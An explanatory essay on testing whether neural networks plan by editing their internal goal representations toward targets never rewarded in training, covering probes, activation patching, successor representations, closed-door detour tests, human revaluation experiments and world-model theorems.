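# Testing for planning by giving a neural network a goal it was never rewarded for

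## What does it mean to give a network a new goal?

Planning means choosing actions by working out where they lead. It is hard to tell from a neural network's behavior whether it plans, because with enough training it can perform a task well out of something like habit. One way to find out is to change the part of the network's internal state that represents its goal and see what it does next.

The simplest example is a mouse in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a set of networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. For one of these networks, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 patch at the top right during training. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found numbers inside that network that track the cheese's position.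 When the cheese is on a different square, a different number goes up. They tried raising the number for a square well away from the corner by hand, without changing the picture of the maze, to see whether the mouse would take the right turn at each fork to reach that square. This partly worked. How to interpret such a success depends on exactly what the edit changed and what else could have made the mouse walk there.

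### Networks, policies and goals

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it gets from the layer before by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The numbers each layer computes are called activations, and they change with the input. The maze network has about 3.5 million weights. Roughly halfway through, it computes 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. Each grid is a coarse map of the maze, in which each activation corresponds to one patch of floor. Eleven of the grids track the cheese's location.

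This network is a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a policy as a choice of action at each state. The maze policy observes a picture 64 pixels square and assigns a probability to each of five actions: four moves and standing still. During training, each episode in which the mouse reached the cheese ended with a reward of +10, and the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make the moves that had led there more likely. Training ran for 200 million steps across 100,000 mazes. The reward goes to the training algorithm, never to the finished policy, so whatever sends the mouse towards the cheese after training has to come from the weights, the activations and the picture.

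The word "goal" therefore has to refer to something inside the system. *A generative spiking neural-network model of goal-directed behaviour and one-step planning*, a model of how animals act, uses the word for internal representations of desired states of the world, which is close to what the test needs. A goal representation is a part of a system's internal state that stands for the target the system is trying to reach and that its behaviour depends on. A goal edit directly changes that part, without further training, so that it stands for a different target. The target is a novel goal if reaching it never brought the system a reward in training, though some goals are much more novel than others.

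### Reading information out and changing it

A goal representation has to stand for something, and behaviour has to depend on it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

For the first, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*. It multiplies each weight by the matching entry in the activations *g*, adds the products to get a score *w*ₖ · *g*, and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe correctly identifies the cheese's square in mazes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about where the cheese is.

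A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care on this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and Huang and Chang (2025) give an example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at the shapes' positions with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe could read little about the total from the same positions, yet replacing the activations there changed the answer from one to two, or from two to one.

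Their method, activation patching, runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap within a single probe. Knocking out features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output much more than knocking out the same number of features that only the probe used.

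A steering vector is another way to change activations. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) defines it as a constant vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, which changes the output and leaves the weights as they were. A common recipe, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) sets out, is to run a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" in the same way, from one maze with and without its cheese:

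*A*′ = *A* + α (*A*<sub>with cheese</sub> − *A*<sub>without cheese</sub>)

Here *A* stands for the activations at the chosen layer and α sets the strength, so α = −1 subtracts the cheese vector. The vector can also come from a probe. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and added a probe's weights *w*ₖ to the agent's activations to make it register answer *k*. Many steering vectors only strengthen or weaken a tendency. The cheese vector, for example, makes the agent less drawn to the cheese but doesn't give it a new place to go.

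### Planning, and what can pass for it

Planning is choosing actions by working out and comparing their future consequences for a goal. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines human planning as simulating possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Planning is usually described as a search through a tree of possible futures, which grows quickly. With *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *K*ᴺ possible sequences, so four options at each of ten steps give more than a million.

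Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that could also fit a network that nobody had built to search. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. It can make the predictions by any means. Evaluation is the hard part to establish, because a network could hold a readable representation of the route it is about to take without ever having compared that route with another.

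The rival explanation is that the agent has stored goal-action pairs, which are learned links from a particular goal and situation to a particular action. In a building with ten junctions, an agent rewarded in training for reaching any of four rooms, A to D, would need forty entries to cover every case. One entry might be to go left at the first junction when the goal is A. An agent that looks up the right entry takes the shortest route every time without working out the consequences of its actions, because it learned the entries by trial and error during training. Dolan and Dayan describe this kind of control as using memory in place of computation. For rooms A to D, the agent's routes will be the same as a planner's.

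Experimenters often find success hard to interpret because habit can produce the same choices as planning. Dolan and Dayan mention a learning task in which a planning system and a habit system make identical choices in the final phase, for different reasons. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, point out that animals trained for a long time on a few task layouts may learn to recognise each layout and respond to it by habit, and simulations of this strategy closely resemble planning. Failure is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that an agent on a grid can miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the grid.

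The planner and the table differ when the goal is a fifth room, E, where neither was ever rewarded. A planner that has learned how the rooms connect can work out a route to E, but the table has no row for E.

### The five steps of the test

The test builds on that missing row.

1. Find a candidate goal representation. Mini and colleagues did this by eye, comparing the same maze with the cheese in different places and looking for grids whose bright spot moved with it. Bush and colleagues used probes, and trained a second set on the agent's raw observation for comparison. If a probe does just as well on the raw observation, the probe may be doing the work itself.

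2. Show that behaviour depends on it. Patching suits this step. Take the candidate activations from a second maze and copy them into the first. If they carry the position of the cheese and little else, a second maze with its cheese in the same square should leave the mouse's moves alone, and one with its cheese elsewhere should change them.

3. Set it to a target that never brought a reward in training. For the maze network this means a square outside the top-right patch. The edit should supply the destination only. If the researcher also writes in the turns along the way, the route is the researcher's work.

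4. Leave the input and the weights alone. The network gets the same picture with the same walls. It gets no practice on the new target either, since practice could simply add the missing row to the table. The maze network computes everything afresh from each picture, so the researcher has to repeat the edit at every step.

5. Score the whole route, against the best available route and against controls.

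The last step takes the most care, because arrival alone is weak evidence of planning. A mouse that wanders long enough will reach almost any place, and an agent following a simple rule can reach many. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that headed for the nearest region whose internal representation resembled that of its goal, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal.

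Pereira and colleagues developed a good way to score the routes of real mice. Their mice ran to a lit tower in a 6-by-6 grid of towers joined by removable walkways. The researchers counted how many steps each mouse took beyond the shortest path. They also identified the junctions where two strategies lead to different choices. One strategy is to head straight for the light, and the other is to follow the shortest open path, which may at first lead away from it. Only choices at these junctions can distinguish the strategies, and in the team's first, hand-designed maze, the strategies led to the same choice for most pairs of position and goal. So the team generated 170,000 layouts by computer and chose two from among those that best balanced frequent differences between the strategies with varied structure. Finally, they compared the mice with simulated agents that followed each strategy with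 various amounts of random error.

The maze network's mazes are less helpful because they have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares. A mouse that reaches its target without a wrong turn has chosen correctly at the forks, but it had no other direct route to take. These mazes therefore can't show that an agent prefers a short route to a long one.

The edit also needs controls. Adding a large enough set of numbers to a network disturbs it, and a disturbed agent sometimes ends up where the researcher hoped. Bush and colleagues repeated their Sokoban edits with random vectors of similar size. In one set of levels, the random vectors produced the desired route about three times in ten, while the real ones produced it more than nine times in ten. Without that comparison, a researcher might have taken a 30% success rate as evidence that the edit worked. The unedited agent is also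 a useful control, since it will visit a target that lies on its way to the old corner.

### Why not just move the cheese?

It would be much easier to move the cheese in the picture. Langosco and colleagues did this with a mouse whose cheese had always been in the corner during training, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They argue that the mouse could find its way perfectly well but had learned to head for the corner, because the cheese was always there in training. This explains the result better than an inability to find its way to new places. Moving the cheese tests both what the agent's goal is and whether it can reach a new one, so a failure does not show whether the agent lacked the new goal or the ability to reach it.

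A success would be ambiguous too. A new picture changes activations throughout the network, so the mouse might reach the cheese by following a rule such as stepping towards a nearby yellow patch, rather than by planning. This is a real possibility for the network that Mini and colleagues studied. The mouse went to the moved cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and knowing how near the cheese was helped to predict which.

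An edit changes only the chosen activations. The picture, the walls and the starting square are the same in both runs, so any change in the route comes from the edit. The drawback is that the edit may miss part of the goal representation. Moving the cheese redirected the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven grids did, which Mini and colleagues take as a sign that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Those parts still mark the cheese's original square as long as it remains in the picture, so a mouse that wavers after an edit may be responding to two targets at once.

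## Why would a planner pass where memorised responses fail?

A network with no memorised action for its new goal will usually do what it learned to do for the most similar goals, and sometimes that reaches the new goal. A small example shows where its route would differ from a planner's.

Eight rooms, numbered clockwise from 0 to 7, form a ring with doors only between neighbours. An agent first wanders round the whole ring with no reward anywhere. In each training trial, it then starts in room 0 and gets a reward when it reaches the goal, which is room 1, 2 or 3. After training, a researcher edits the goal representation so that it stands for room 6, which the agent has visited but never been rewarded for reaching. Room 6 is two steps from room 0 going anticlockwise, through room 7, and six steps going clockwise, through rooms 1 to 5.

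### Three ways to arrive

Suppose the agent has stored goal-action pairs. It needs one pair to reach room 1, two to reach room 2 and three to reach room 3, and all six pairs have the same action, which is to go clockwise. When the goal becomes room 6, the agent reuses the action stored for one of the trained goals, and it doesn't matter which, because the action is always the same. It goes clockwise, keeps reusing that action in rooms 3, 4 and 5, and reaches room 6 after six steps. It never uses the fact that room 7 leads to room 6.

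An agent that picks a door at random in every room also reaches room 6. In a ring of *n* rooms, a random walk takes an average of *k*(*n* − *k*) steps to reach a room *k* steps away, or 2 × 6 = 12 steps here. If the researcher sets no time limit and records only whether the agent reached room 6, both agents score 100%.

A planner can use what it learned while wandering. One way is to extend possible routes a step at a time in both directions. After one step the routes reach rooms 1 and 7, and after two they reach rooms 2 and 6. Room 6 is the goal, so the planner takes the first move of that route and goes anticlockwise. Another way is to compare what each direction is worth. Models of planning usually shrink a reward by a discount factor γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 after two steps and 0.53 after six, so anticlockwise wins again.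 Every rewarded trip in training began with a clockwise move, and the planner still turns the other way. (A planner can also get this wrong, for instance if a bad rule of thumb guides its search.)

### How much one correct turn shows

The first move provides nearly all the evidence in the ring, because an agent that has reached room 7 only has to avoid turning back. A random agent choosing between two doors makes the right first move half the time, so one correct first move is weak evidence.

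Longer routes are harder to complete by chance. If a maze has ten forks between the start and the target, with two ways on at each, an agent that chooses at random gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. It gets at least eight right about 5.5% of the time. These figures only hold if the choices are independent. Repeating the same ring trial ten times adds no evidence if the network always makes the same move in the same situation. A researcher who tries a thousand different edits should expect about one perfect run of ten by luck, so the count has to include the failures as well as the successes.

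A bias towards turning one way is a bigger worry than luck. From room 0, the shortest route to rooms 5, 6 and 7 is anticlockwise, and room 4 is equally far in both directions. If the edit only disrupts the network, and the disrupted network happens to turn anticlockwise, it will make the right first move for every untrained goal. Starting some trials in other rooms solves this, because the right first move is then sometimes clockwise, as it is from room 4 to room 6.

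### A stored map passes too

If the agent turns anticlockwise for room 6 and clockwise for trials that begin in room 4, that would rule out the six memorised pairs as the explanation, but the agent might still not be planning. It could have worked out the consequences of its movements long before, stored them, and now be looking them up.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of the idea in machine learning and neuroscience, distinguish between a model that an agent can run forward and a store of answers that it has already computed. Given enough time, an agent with a model can answer almost any question about what will happen. Stored answers are quicker to use, but they cover only certain questions. The best-known store of this kind is the successor representation, a table *M* with a row and a column for every state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues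 (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, define each entry as

*M*(*s*, *s*′) = E[ Σ<sub>t≥0</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> · 1(*s*<sub>t</sub> = *s*′) | *s*<sub>0</sub> = *s* ]

The term 1(*s*<sub>t</sub> = *s*′) equals 1 if the agent is in state *s*′ at time *t* and 0 otherwise. So *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of visits to *s*′ by an agent starting in *s*, with later visits counting for less.

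The table is useful because it keeps places separate from rewards. Let *r* list the reward in each state, and let *T* list the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there, is the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step ahead, and so on. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals learn about several kinds of reward, sets out the rearrangement:

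*V* = *r* + γ*Tr* + γ²*T*²*r* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …) *r* = *Mr*

Here *I* is the table that leaves *r* unchanged. The bracket contains no rewards, so an agent can learn *M* once and only has to put a new *r* into the formula when the goal changes.

In the ring, suppose that the agent learned *M* while wandering at random, with γ = 0.9. The row for room 0 is then:

| Room | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
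|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted visits from room 0 | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.56 |

The other rows have the same numbers, shifted round the ring, so a room one step from the goal always has value 1.56 and a room three steps away has value 0.81. When the goal is room 2, *r* is 1 for room 2 and 0 everywhere else. Room 1 then has value 1.56 and room 7 has value 0.81, so the agent steps clockwise into room 1. When the researcher moves the 1 in *r* to room 6, the two values swap and the agent steps anticlockwise into room 7. The agent takes the two-step route to room 6, which never brought it a reward, because it calculates the two values by multiplying and adding, then compares them.

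This agent has not examined any sequence of moves. Russek and colleagues point out that the calculation for each state takes a single step, which one layer of a neural network could perform, but it requires storing *S*² numbers for *S* states, or 64 for the ring. The goal edit alone would not distinguish this agent from a planner.

### The map depends on how the agent moved

*M* counts the visits the agent would make if it kept behaving as it did when it learned the table, so the counts change when the policy changes. Carvalho and colleagues show this for an agent on a small grid. When the agent moved at random, its expected discounted visits to one square on the way to the goal came to 0.16. Under the best policy for that goal, they rose to 0.66, and visits to squares off the route fell to zero.

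This matters for the test because a trained network no longer moves at random. Suppose the ring agent learned *M* while always going clockwise. It would then need seven steps to reach room 6 from room 7, but only five from room 1. With the goal set to room 6, room 1 is worth 1.04 and room 7 only 0.84, so the agent goes the long way round, clockwise, just as the agent with memorised pairs does. If it learned *M* only from its training trips, which all ended by room 3, the column for room 6 would contain only zeros, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either door. An agent whose first move is clockwise may therefore still have a map, but one learned from the wrong kind of experience.

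Russek and colleagues simulated a case like this. Their agent learned to walk from two starting points to a reward in one part of a maze. They then put a larger reward in another part and started the agent there so it could learn about it. Back at one of the old starting points, the agent still headed for the smaller reward, because its table contained no visits to the larger one's location. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* examines how the same dependence on past visits affects what an agent can learn by exploring before there is any reward.

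Carvalho and colleagues describe a partial remedy that still needs no search, called generalised policy improvement. The agent stores a separate table for each of several policies and, for each possible action, uses the table that gives the highest value. The ring agent could have one table for always going clockwise and one for always going anticlockwise. With the goal in room 6, the best value is then 1.58 for a first step into room 7 and 1.28 for a first step into room 1. The agent turns anticlockwise again, which looks like planning but only requires comparing values from two fixed policies.

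### Closing a door

To tell a stored map from a planner, the researcher has to change something already stored in the map *M*, such as the doors. Changing the rewards isn't enough, because *M* doesn't include them.

So in the second version of the test, the researcher edits the goal to room 6 as before, but also closes the door between rooms 6 and 7, where the agent can see that it is shut. The only way to room 6 is now clockwise, in six steps. A planner works out the consequences of going anticlockwise with the door closed, finds that room 7 is a dead end, and goes clockwise. The agent with a stored map looks up the old numbers, which are still 1.56 for room 7 and 0.81 for room 1, so it walks to the closed door. From there it can only go back to room 0, where it compares the same two numbers and returns to room 7. It will keep doing this for ever unless it updates the numbers.

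With the table *M* learned from random wandering, the first moves from room 0 are:

| | Goal edited to room 6 | Goal edited to room 6, door between 6 and 7 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-action pairs | clockwise | clockwise |
| Stored map | anticlockwise | anticlockwise |
| Planner | anticlockwise | clockwise |

Both columns are needed, because the planner makes the same move as the stored map in the first and the same move as the memorised pairs in the second. In the second column, an agent that knows nothing about the ring therefore looks as if it has found a detour. The goal edit distinguishes memorised pairs from knowledge of the ring that doesn't depend on the goal, but only the two changes together distinguish a stored map from planning.

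Russek and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated an agent with a successor table in two maze tasks, modelled on classic experiments with rats. In the first, the agent wandered through a maze and then learned that a particular square held a reward. It immediately chose the shortest path from the start. In the second, a detour task, the agent learned a route to a reward, then was placed next to a new barrier and learned that the route was blocked. This changed the table's row for the square beside the barrier but not the rows for earlier squares, so the agent still walked from the start straight towards the barrier. The researchers tried a wide range of settings, such as different learning rates, and the agent failed the detour task with all of them.

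They also simulated two ways of repairing the table. One agent stored the one-step probabilities *T* and recalculated the whole table as *M* = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹ before each choice. It found the detour at once but still failed when a new reward called for a change of policy. Another agent updated its predictions by replaying remembered moves between trials. After 10,000 replayed moves it passed every task, including the one with the larger reward, but with too few it did no better than the unrepaired table. Passing the closed-door version therefore shows that an agent has updated its predictions, which it can do in more than one way. An agent that recalculates *M* works out consequences without examining routes one by one. The time between seeing the door and choosing also matters, so a researcher who wants to catch a stored map should score the first move after the door closes.

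The closed door changes the network's input, so the researcher should also run the unedited network with the door closed. That network will also move clockwise first, because its goal is still room 1, 2 or 3. The effect of the edit shows only later, when the unedited network stops at its old goal and the edited one continues to room 6. The closure also has to be new to the network, because if training included rings with different doors shut, the network could have learned a separate map for each arrangement and selected the right one from its input.

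### What people do

Psychologists have used the same two changes to test whether people rely on stored maps. They call a change in the rewards "reward revaluation" and a change in what leads to what "transition revaluation". If people always plan, they should adapt equally well to both. If they rely only on a stored map like *M*, they should adapt to new rewards but not to new connections. If they rely only on habits, they should adapt to neither.

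Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested this with pictures. In the first phase of each game, participants watched two chains of three pictures, A–B–C and D–E–F, each ending in a reward. In the second phase they saw only the later parts, starting from B or E. In some games the rewards at C and F had changed places. In others the rewards stayed the same, but B now led to F and E led to C. Either change reversed whether A or D was the better place to start. Finally, participants said whether they would rather start from A or D, neither of which they had seen since the first phase.

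The analysis covered 58 people, who each played eight games with swapped rewards, eight with swapped connections and four with no change. Their preferences moved towards the better start after both kinds of swap, but moved further after swapped rewards. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred (*t*(57) = 2.89). Preferences still moved far more after swapped connections than in the games with no change (*t*(57) = 9.05). People also took longest to answer after swapped connections, as one would expect if they sometimes had to work out the answer afresh.

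A planner with perfect knowledge wouldn't show this difference, and an agent with only a stored map wouldn't have adjusted at all after the connections changed. A mixture of the two best fitted Momennejad and colleagues' results. A simpler explanation might be that people always plan but learn about new connections more slowly than about new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which used a similar task with 130 low-risk drinkers, includes a simulation of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections.

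A second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues addresses this objection. They recruited 115 people online and included the 88 who learned the task well enough. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then between final rooms with different rewards. The researchers kept the two earlier changes and added a third, called policy revaluation, in which a large new reward appeared in a final room that had not been worth choosing before. Only a reward had changed, so a planner that learns quickly about rewards should have adapted easily. A stored map would still predict the old choice in the middle room and so miss the new reward.

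Participants then made a single choice from the first room. The odds that they switched to the other door were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two harder conditions. These results suggest that slow learning about connections isn't the whole explanation, and they fit a map that depends on an old policy. They don't prove that people store *M* itself. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a different mechanism, a network with a memory for individual episodes, which reproduces the human difference between the two kinds of revaluation.

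The ring table shows a clean pattern for each kind of agent, but people, who can certainly plan, did not produce one. Tests on networks may also give mixed results that are hard to interpret. A network that goes the right way round a closed door in 70% of trials could be planning in only some trials, or planning in every trial with a poor estimate of which doors are open.

### Must a capable agent contain a map?

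A proof that any agent good enough at reaching new goals must have a model of its surroundings might make these tests unnecessary. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action, taken in each state, is to lead to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, rules that never change, at least two actions, and some way of getting from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state of the world and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. Each goal is built from instructions to be in some state, or take some action, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of instructions to carry out in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth *n* is the length of its longest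 sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, for example, it must be at least 90% as likely to succeed.

Given all this, the agent's policy alone fixes an estimate *P̂* of every one-step probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

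For a move that succeeds half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the model's error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. For rare events, though, even a small error can be large compared with the event's probability.

The proof infers the agent's model from its choices between pairs of goals. For example, say the door from room 7 to room 6 sticks, and opens with some unknown probability *p*. The agent must try the door 100 times, and can choose either to step clockwise first and then get through at most *r* times, or to step anticlockwise first and then get through more than *r* times. Its first step shows which outcome it treats as more likely. When *r* is small, a perfect agent steps anticlockwise. As *r* rises, it switches to clockwise at the median number of successes, which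 is close to 100*p*. If it switches at *r* = 80, then *p* is about 0.8. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the bound. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth *n*.

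The result does not hold for agents whose goals are all one step away. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, need not contain any information about the probabilities. To enter a neighbouring room, the agent only has to pick the door that gives it the best chance, and the same door can be best whether that chance is 90% or 10%. Multi-step goals require the agent to weigh chances against each other.

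Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state of the world. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also showed that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

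None of this shows that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The theorem places no conditions on how the agent computes its actions. It would also apply to a table of memorised pairs that covered the goals the proof relies on, and one could then extract a world model from the table. The theorem doesn't apply to the agent with pairs for rooms 1 to 3, because that agent isn't competent at a wide enough range of goals.

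The successor table shows that an agent can contain a model without using it. If *M* is exact, simple algebra recovers the one-step probabilities: *T* = (*I* − *M*⁻¹)/γ. The 64 numbers in the ring agent's table are therefore enough to work out which rooms adjoin. The agent still walks into the closed door because it only multiplies those numbers by *r*.

The theorem also counts success differently from the ring test. Its goals have no deadline, so an agent that reaches room 6 in two steps does no better than one that takes six or fifty. In the proof for partly hidden worlds, Cifuentes shows that an agent can do as well as possible by making one considered choice at the first step and then moving at random. Cifuentes notes that adding a penalty for taking longer might make the result false.

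## When is a goal new, and when is an edit a change of goal?

The ring agent had never been rewarded for reaching room 6, and the edit was assumed to change only its goal. With a trained network, a researcher has to check both. Some targets are much newer to an agent than others, and an edit that sends the agent somewhere new may have given it a false belief or damaged it.

### Degrees of novelty

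From least new to most new, the target of an edit could be:

1. A rewarded goal in a new situation. The goal is room 2, as it often was in training, but the agent starts in room 5. This isn't a novel goal at all, though it can defeat an agent whose stored goal-action pairs only cover the usual starting point.

2. An old kind of goal in a place that never brought a reward. Room 6 is one example. Another is a maze square outside the top-right patch where the cheese always lay.

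3. A familiar thing that was never a goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes that contain a dish as well as a piece of cheese. Collecting the dish ends the episode, so the best route to the cheese goes round it. The agent has good reason to register where the dish is and none to go there. (If some training mazes put the cheese on the dish, the agent has earned rewards at dishes and the example no longer works.)

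4. A combination that the system has never met. The same paper discusses an agent that learned to reach a yellow diamond, where the intended goal was any diamond, including a red one. A red diamond is a new combination if the agent has met other red things but only yellow diamonds.

5. A kind of thing that the system has no representation for. A network trained on mazes with only walls, a mouse and cheese has never needed to register a teapot.

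A goal edit can't test whether the network can plan to reach a teapot, because it sets an existing representation to a different value, and this network has no value that stands for a teapot. A probe might pick up some trace of the teapot's pixels, but nothing later in the network would use that trace as a destination, so the mouse's failure to reach a teapot wouldn't show whether it can plan. The researcher could train the network on teapots first, but if that training rewarded it for reaching them, they would no longer be a new goal.

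The dish raises a milder version of this problem. A network may represent the dish only as an obstacle, with no link from that representation to whatever sets its destination. Such a network could fail the test even if it plans well.

A new target also doesn't guarantee a useful test. Neither room 4 nor room 6 was ever rewarded, but an agent that keeps going clockwise past room 3 reaches room 4 by one of the two shortest routes.

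To show that a goal is new, a researcher needs to know what happened in training. This is easy for the ring and possible even for a very large set of games. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a network on 94 million online chess games and made sure that none of them were in the test set.

Showing that a goal is new is much harder for a language model trained on much of the written record. Those texts describe people and fictional characters pursuing almost any aim a researcher might choose, often in words that a search would miss. It is also less clear what counts as a reward. Much of the training gives the model credit for predicting the next word, whatever it is, so the model has received credit for producing nearly every word it knows. A researcher who inserts a rhyme word into the model's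 activations can claim at most that the combination is new, such as that word at the end of that line, and can't be sure that even the combination is new.

### A new goal or a false belief?

Suppose a researcher raises a number in one of the maze network's cheese grids and the mouse walks to the matching square. The square may have become the mouse's goal, or the goal may still be the cheese and the network now registers cheese on that square. The mouse would take the same walk in either case.

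A belief, in this sense, is just a part of a system's internal state that represents how things are, while a goal represents how the system will try to make them. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even a thermostat plausibly has both. It can register that the room is at 60 degrees while its target is 70.

The thermostat also shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. If someone raises the target from 70 to 75 degrees, the heating runs until the room reaches 75. If someone instead makes the sensor read 5 degrees too low, the heating also runs until the room reaches 75, because the sensor doesn't read 70 until then. The heater behaves identically in both cases. The difference appears only in something else that uses the reading, such as a wall display, which would end up at 75 with the new target and at 70 with the faulty sensor.

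Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing two of the three among beliefs, desires and actions often helps to predict the third. Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food, and infer its beliefs from its actions. They are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

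Watching the system for longer may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the related result that a researcher can't determine from behaviour alone which goals an agent has and which method it uses to pursue them, however many environments they observe it in. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

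Knowing which activations an edit changed provides extra evidence only if the researcher also knows what those activations stand for, and a probe may not reveal this. The researcher can train a probe for the cheese's position by labeling each maze with the cheese's square, but would have to know the mouse's goal already to label mazes for a goal probe. If the mouse was always seeking the cheese, the two sets of labels would be the same. Chalmers notes more generally that probing works for belief-like states but doesn't obviously extend to goals.

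The researcher therefore needs situations in which a new goal and a false belief lead to different behaviour. Imagine an agent that can pick things up and has also learned to keep away from cheese whenever a red light is on. If the edit stays in place throughout, the predictions are:

| Situation | The square is the new goal | The agent falsely registers cheese on the square |
|---|---|---|
| The agent arrives | It stops | It tries to pick up cheese |
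| Real cheese is nearer, in plain view | It walks past the real cheese | It goes to the real cheese |
| The red light is on | It still goes to the square | It keeps away from the square |

The real maze network's behaviour on reaching the cheese is hard to interpret, because it can't pick things up and its training episodes ended at that point. The agent walking past real cheese is evidence against a false belief only if the edit left the network's record of that cheese intact. If the edit also erased that record, the agent would walk past the cheese anyway.

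In a small network, there may be no difference between registering cheese at a location and trying to get there. If the cheese grids affect only which way the mouse moves, both phrases describe the same numbers.

This ambiguity matters little for the question of planning. If the mouse takes a sensible route to a square where it never earned a reward, it has found that route whether the edit changed its goal or its belief about where the cheese is. The ambiguity matters more for the claim that the network took on a new goal. If the edit only created a false belief about the cheese's location, the mouse still has its original goal of reaching the cheese.

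Some systems are designed to keep goals separate from beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a model that predicts which of 24 places an agent will visit. The model has one slot for the kinds of place the agent prefers and another for the places the agent believes are open, so a researcher can change either without changing the other. An ordinary trained network has no such labelled slots.

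A new route doesn't prove that the goal has changed either. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* describes an experiment in an environment with four rooms. The researchers made the agent's representation of every position in one room the exact opposite of its representation of the goal. The agent found other routes around that room and still reached the same goal.

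### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can also put a network into a state that it never enters by itself, and this is more likely with novel goals. While the ring agent was earning rewards, its goal representation only represented rooms 1, 2 and 3, so the rest of the network never had to respond to the pattern for room 6.

Even a mixture of two normal states can be abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network has two activations, and every normal state, plotted as a point, lies within a distance *r* of the origin. Two such states are (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). Copying the second activation from (0, *r*) into (*r*, 0) gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the origin, or 41% further out than any normal state. The team also tested three popular editing methods on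 real networks, and all three moved activations away from their normal range.

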